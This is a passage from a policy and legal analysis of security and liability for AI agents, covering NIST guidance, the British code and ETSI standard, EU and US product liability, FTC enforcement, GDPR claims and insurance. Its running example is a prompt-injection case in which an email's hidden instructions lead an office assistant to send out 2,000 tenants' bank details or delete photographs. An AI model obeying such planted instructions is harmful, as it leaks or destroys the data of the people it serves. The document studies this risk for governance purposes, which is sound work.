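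Government purchasing could close some of the gap. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support the evaluation of AI at the purchasing stage. If CAISI repeated its hijacking tests at that stage, agencies could compare how well products resist hijacking before choosing one. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracting rules.

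Advice can also gain force through a regulator. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with sections on vendors, cyber security and audit. Examiners will question a bank that cannot explain why its payment agent has access to every account, even though no statute mentions agents. Both examiners and banks need a benchmark for what is reasonable, and a finished NIST overlay would be an obvious one.

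Private audits have much the same effect. Large customers often ask a supplier for an audit report before they sign a contract, so suppliers who want their business need the controls on the auditor's checklist. But an audit is useful only for what the auditor tests, and Cline did not answer Khan's report even though it was SOC 2 compliant.

### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain produced a finished document faster than the United States, publishing its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code's 13 voluntary principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. It covers integrators, because its definition of "developers" includes businesses that adapt a model or build a system around one. It sets separate expectations for the "system operators" who run the resulting system.

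Several of its provisions fit the mailbox assistant. When an AI system connects to other systems, it should have only the permissions its function requires, and the risks of those permissions should be assessed. Operators should log what the system and its users do so that they can investigate incidents. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

The British government always intended the code to become an international standard, and took it to ETSI. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and the European standard EN 304 223 in January 2026, the same month CAISI was asking its first questions about agents. ETSI changed little of the substance, keeping the 13 principles and dividing them into 72 provisions that an organisation can track individually. The larger change was in status, because national standards bodies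 across Europe approved the document, and buyers elsewhere in Europe are more likely to cite a European standard in a contract than a British government code.

Neither document is binding by itself, and neither goes into as much technical detail as NIST intends to. A company that accepts the provision on permissions still has to work out how to issue a token that grants access to only one folder. NIST's practice guide is supposed to show how to do this.

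Britain's rules for internet-connected consumer devices are a precedent for what could happen next. In 2018 Britain published a voluntary code, also with 13 guidelines, which ETSI turned into a European standard. Parliament later based legal duties on three of the guidelines: no universal default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a clear statement of how long a device will receive updates. Those duties took effect in April 2024, five and a half years after the code. Companies could try the rules before they became law, but a similar wait would delay legal duties for agents until about 2030.

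### Adoption, audits and influence

Standards suit this problem because they can apply whichever model a firm uses and however large its training run was. For example, they can call for an integrator to withhold a permission and a deployer to review it each quarter. A standards body can also revise them without waiting for a legislature. The overlays suggest that this ability to revise quickly is partly theoretical, although NIST's blog posts gave firms something usable while the formal documents were late.

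Adoption is a bigger worry, because NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. A law firm that connects an agent to all its clients' files has no federal contract, bank examiner or FedRAMP assessor to satisfy, and may never read the guidance. It may still benefit if a supplier sells everyone the version it made for the government, but the supplier can also sell the government a locked-down edition and leave the ordinary one unchanged. NIST accepts that the secure option will have to be the easy one for consumers.

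Industry influence is harder to judge. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients that those who took part early might shape standards before the standards affected purchasing and supervision. A joint filing from two industry coalitions, published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, recommended internal assessments as the baseline for organisations that deploy agents, which would be cheaper for the coalitions' members than outside inspections but also weaker.

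Still, NIST could hardly write useful guidance without input from the companies that build agents. It posts the responses to CAISI's request publicly, so anyone can compare what companies asked for with what they got. The most worrying influence would be harder to notice, because it would produce requirements so general that every existing product already meets them.

Vague requirements also encourage box-ticking. An auditor can confirm that a firm has a least-privilege policy and a separate account for each agent without discovering that one of those accounts can read every mailbox. NIST could make this much less likely by including a test with each control in the agent overlays. For least privilege, the assessor would sign in with the agent's token and try to open the payroll file.

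## Liability, consumer protection and insurance

Liability, consumer protection and insurance mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, so they don't depend on a model's size or release date. A small firm that connects an agent to its customers' files may never sell to the federal government or deal with a bank examiner, but its customers can sue if the agent leaks their data.

Suppose a lettings agency with ten staff uses an AI office assistant that reads all its mail and can open its files. A stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, sending the stranger a spreadsheet with the names, addresses and bank details of 2,000 tenants. The agency spends $60,000 on lawyers, investigators and letters to tenants, and a few tenants lose money to fraud. Who can recover these losses depends heavily on whether the agency is in the United States or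 Europe.

### What the EU's directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain damage that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirm that software is a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. An assistant therefore counts as a product whether an employee installs it or opens it in a browser, a difference that could matter under the Cyber Resilience Act. The integrator would normally be the manufacturer. A developer whose model is a defective component can also be liable, and neither can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.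 Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

The directive also covers products that a company puts into service in the EU without selling them, and it counts a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer. It might therefore apply to an unreleased agent that a developer uses in its European business, though courts would have to decide whether a security test counts as that kind of use.

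The directive is much narrower about losses. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

A leak is none of these. The recitals distinguish leaked data from destroyed data, and under them neither a privacy infringement nor *pure economic loss* (financial loss without injury or damage to property) is enough by itself for a claim. So the agency has no claim under the directive, and neither do most of its tenants, although a tenant who developed a diagnosed illness because of the leak might have one. For the same reason, the directive would not cover the thefts of prompts from inference providers.

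The result would be different if the malicious email had reached a private user's assistant and made it delete ten years of family photographs. The user could claim the cost of recovering them, but might have no loss to claim if they could be restored from a backup for free.

### Defects, updates and proof

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, what they can be expected to connect it to, and any security requirements relevant to safety. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements apply, courts will presume that a product is defective if it fails one that protects against the kind of damage suffered. The manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim the same compensation even if an attacker contributed to the damage.

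According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so an integrator could not avoid liability for the lost photographs just by telling users that prompt injection is unavoidable. A manufacturer that can still update its product remains responsible for defects caused by missing security updates. The Cyber Resilience Act requires updates, though the directive does not. Prighter's *Recital 31*, a reprint of part of that Act, explains how the two laws relate. A court can reduce the compensation if the user negligently failed to install an available update.

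A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to prove for prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly for years. The manufacturer's better argument is that the public does not expect any assistant to resist every attack. A court might accept this argument about the model but still find the product defective because it deleted files permanently without asking.

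The victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Three rules make this easier:

1. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
2. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works.

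The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. These rules would still help the owner of the photographs a good deal, because the companies running the assistant may be the only ones with records of what it read before it deleted the photographs.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished, publishing its act on 27 October. If a country is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive, but only as far as the wording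 of that law allows.

The national laws should be almost identical, because the directive forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient except where it allows this. Reed Smith still found some differences. Finland will keep manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, which the directive allows. Finland and Sweden also proposed a lower threshold for "excessive difficulties", which the directive might not allow.

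The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) records that a business association thought the product liability bill covered too much, while a consumer group wanted stronger rights to evidence. Parliament moved towards the consumer group's position. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can now order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence even if they are not the ones being sued. Someone suing an integrator could therefore ask for the model developer's records, but the developer may withhold trade secrets, and courts do not presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence.

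Assistants already on the market stay under the old rules at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

### Why American claims are harder

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so product liability is mostly a matter of state law. An influential 1998 summary of that law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defines a product as tangible property and includes other things only if people buy and use them in a similar way. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than as a product.

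Some judges now decide whether software counts as a product by looking at what the claim is about. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot that her son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a missing approval step in an email assistant could be a design defect. But this was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the companies later agreed to settle.

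Even if the assistant is a product, the *economic loss rule* generally prevents a buyer from suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs) over purely financial losses. The buyer has to rely on the contract instead. The agency's $60,000 is a financial loss, and its contract probably limits what it can recover. Software companies commonly disclaim any promise that their products are secure and cap their liability at a year's fees. If the assistant costs $30 per user per month, the cap is

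10 × $30 × 12 = $3,600,

or 6% of the agency's loss. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but a ten-person agency usually has to accept the standard terms.

The tenants never signed that contract, and their best claim may be against the agency. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's supreme court let a hospital group's employees sue it for negligence after thieves stole their personal data. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect data it had collected, even though the losses were financial. Courts in some other states have applied the economic loss rule more strictly. In federal court, tenants might also struggle to show the concrete harm needed to claim damages if nobody had misused their data.

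### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, as when an inference provider promises zero retention but stores prompts anyway. A practice is *unfair* if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

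*FTC v. Wyndham* established that poor security can be an unfair business practice. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to over $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords, while its privacy policy promised careful protection. Wyndham replied that Congress had not given the FTC power over cyber security, and that nobody had told companies what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. Wyndham settled that December, accepting security obligations for 20 years but paying no fine.

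The court thought Wyndham should have recognised the risk after the earlier break-ins. Similarly, an integrator would be in a weak position if it let an assistant send files without approval even after its own tests showed that the assistant obeyed planted instructions.

The FTC's main limitation is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. The order has to be specific, because in 2018 another appeals court threw out an order that merely told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable security programme. An order requiring approval before an assistant sends files would be much easier to enforce.

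On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the FTC was also expected to examine METR, one of the groups that reviewed the attack.

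About two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and demands records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios report relayed by The News International (*OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

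The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm if agents they instruct in cyber security tests hack someone. But an unfairness case over the summer's break-ins could be difficult, because the FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers, and the known victims were organisations that lost little. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC could instead compare the companies' promises about safety with what their staff knew.

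### Claims over the leaked records

In the EU, the tenants' best claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress when an organisation breaks data-protection rules. The Product Liability Directive leaves that right intact. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a hack does not by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate. The court also accepted that people's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. The lettings agency would find it hard to justify giving an email assistant access to every tenant's bank details.

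| Whom to sue | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The agency and tenants can claim under national law, if anyone can find the attacker | The same, and victims with large enough losses can use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Agency, as deployer | Tenants can claim under the GDPR | Tenants can claim negligence in some states; the FTC could also act |
| Integrator | The agency can claim under its contract; tenants can use the GDPR if the integrator handled the records for the agency and broke its own duties | The agency can claim under its contract, up to the cap; the FTC could also act |
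| Model developer | Probably nothing, unless it also handled the records and broke its duties under the GDPR | Probably nothing, because it has no contract with the agency and the losses are financial |

The agency is the easiest party to sue in both the EU and the US, although it knew the least about how the assistant worked. In the EU, a tenant can recover the full loss from any organisation responsible under the GDPR, and that organisation can then seek a share from the others. In the US, the agency might pay its tenants and recover only $3,600 from the integrator.

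### Exclusions and cover for agents

The agency would probably turn to its insurer. Older policies often neither mentioned nor excluded AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. That began to change in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three clauses excluding harm from generative AI. The broadest removes a firm's general liability cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, according to Verisk's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

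By April, five large insurers had filed with state regulators to use these clauses or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. This evidence doesn't establish the headline's claim, because a filing allows an insurer to use a clause but doesn't show how many customers have it. AIG, for instance, told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler expected the extent of use to become clear only as firms renewed their policies.

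These clauses might make little difference to the agency, because many general liability policies already exclude data breaches. Its cyber policy matters more. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* says such policies may cover AI-related breaches, but insurers are amending many of them to exclude particular AI risks. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* says most cyber policies assume a security event such as unauthorised access, whereas an agent can cause a loss using access the firm gave it. The agency could argue that the email was an attack, but its insurer could reply that nobody had logged in or stolen a password.

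Some insurers now sell cover for this gap. Armilla AI (2026) advertises policies of up to $25 million that cover agents' mistakes and leaks through AI output without a conventional breach. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) offer a package that sets rules for dividing a loss between cyber and AI cover, which could spare the agency a dispute between two insurers. Both descriptions come from the sellers' press releases. Cowbell plans to offer a policy for small and medium-sized American firms from 1 January 2027. It is designed for cases where an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without required approval or exposes data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

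### How insurers can influence security

An insurer can refuse cover or charge more unless a firm takes precautions. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before it covers them and checks customers' risk management against international standards. Other insurers could ask whether each agent has its own identity and whether a person must approve outgoing files. A firm that has never read NIST's guidance might well take notice when its insurer asks these questions.

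In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm that wrongly told its insurer it had an approval step for its AI agent could lose its cover in the same way.

Such conditions reward a firm for making its agent safer, but a blanket exclusion does not. *The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, quotes an exclusion proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under it, a firm that limited its agent's permissions would be no better covered than one that did not. The exclusion might lead some firms to avoid agents, but others would use them uninsured, and customers harmed as a result might find nobody able to pay for their losses.

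Insurers also know little from experience about which precautions work. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND told Reuters that AI developers themselves are still learning what security controls they need. With few past claims to study, an insurer may set its conditions by guesswork.

Pricing is harder still because many firms use the same few models and products. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $60,000 leak. Its average annual cost is

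10,000 × 0.01 × $60,000 = $6 million,

or $600 per firm. If the leaks are independent, the number of claims will nearly always be between 70 and 130, so the insurer can plan for them. But suppose all 10,000 firms use one assistant, and the 1% is the chance that an attacker finds a flaw and uses it against them all. The average cost is the same, but in the bad year the insurer owes $600 million. EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind, because the same weakness was present in a product that many firms used.

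Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but thousands of linked claims are a different problem. Insurers can limit the risk by capping what they pay or restricting how many customers rely on one product. Both measures leave more of the loss with the firms or their customers.

### Whether the prospect of paying prevents harm

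The argument for liability is that a company will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would otherwise have to pay for. Suppose an integrator has 5,000 customers like the lettings agency, and an approval step would cut each one's annual chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%. The step would prevent 75 leaks a year, which at $60,000 each would have cost $4.5 million. If it costs the integrator $1 million a year in engineering and lost sales, it is worth having. But with liability capped at $3,600 per customer, the integrator would save only $270,000, so it has a financial reason to leave the step out.

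These figures are invented, and companies also care about their reputation, but the example shows why the amount of liability matters less than who bears it. The agency pays most of the cost of the leak but cannot redesign the assistant. It can restrict the assistant's access to files if the integrator offers that setting and the agency understands why the restriction is needed.

Liability also deters only if victims can find out what happened. The letting agency might not notice an attack like EchoLeak, and tenants who suffer fraud months later may never connect it with an email sent to the agency. The EU's rules on evidence help people who already suspect a product. If integrators had to keep records of what an assistant read and sent, the agency could trace the leak and warn tenants who suspect nothing.

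Dividing the blame is also difficult. The agency allowed access to the bank details, the integrator left out an approval step, and the developer's model followed a stranger's instructions. Making any one of them pay the tenants in full protects the tenants, but a rich developer could end up paying for harm caused by permissions it never chose. That risk is a reason to let the companies recover money from one another, but it doesn't justify making the tenants prove each company's share.

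The case for liability is strongest where one company could have prevented the harm with a familiar and testable control. A court can decide whether an assistant should ask for approval before it sends a file of bank details without deciding how well a language model ought to resist prompt injection. American states could make integrators liable when such controls are missing and forbid them to cap that liability in contracts with small firms. Integrators would probably raise prices to cover the risk, but the approval step in the example would cost $1 million a year, or only $200 for each of the 5,000 customers.
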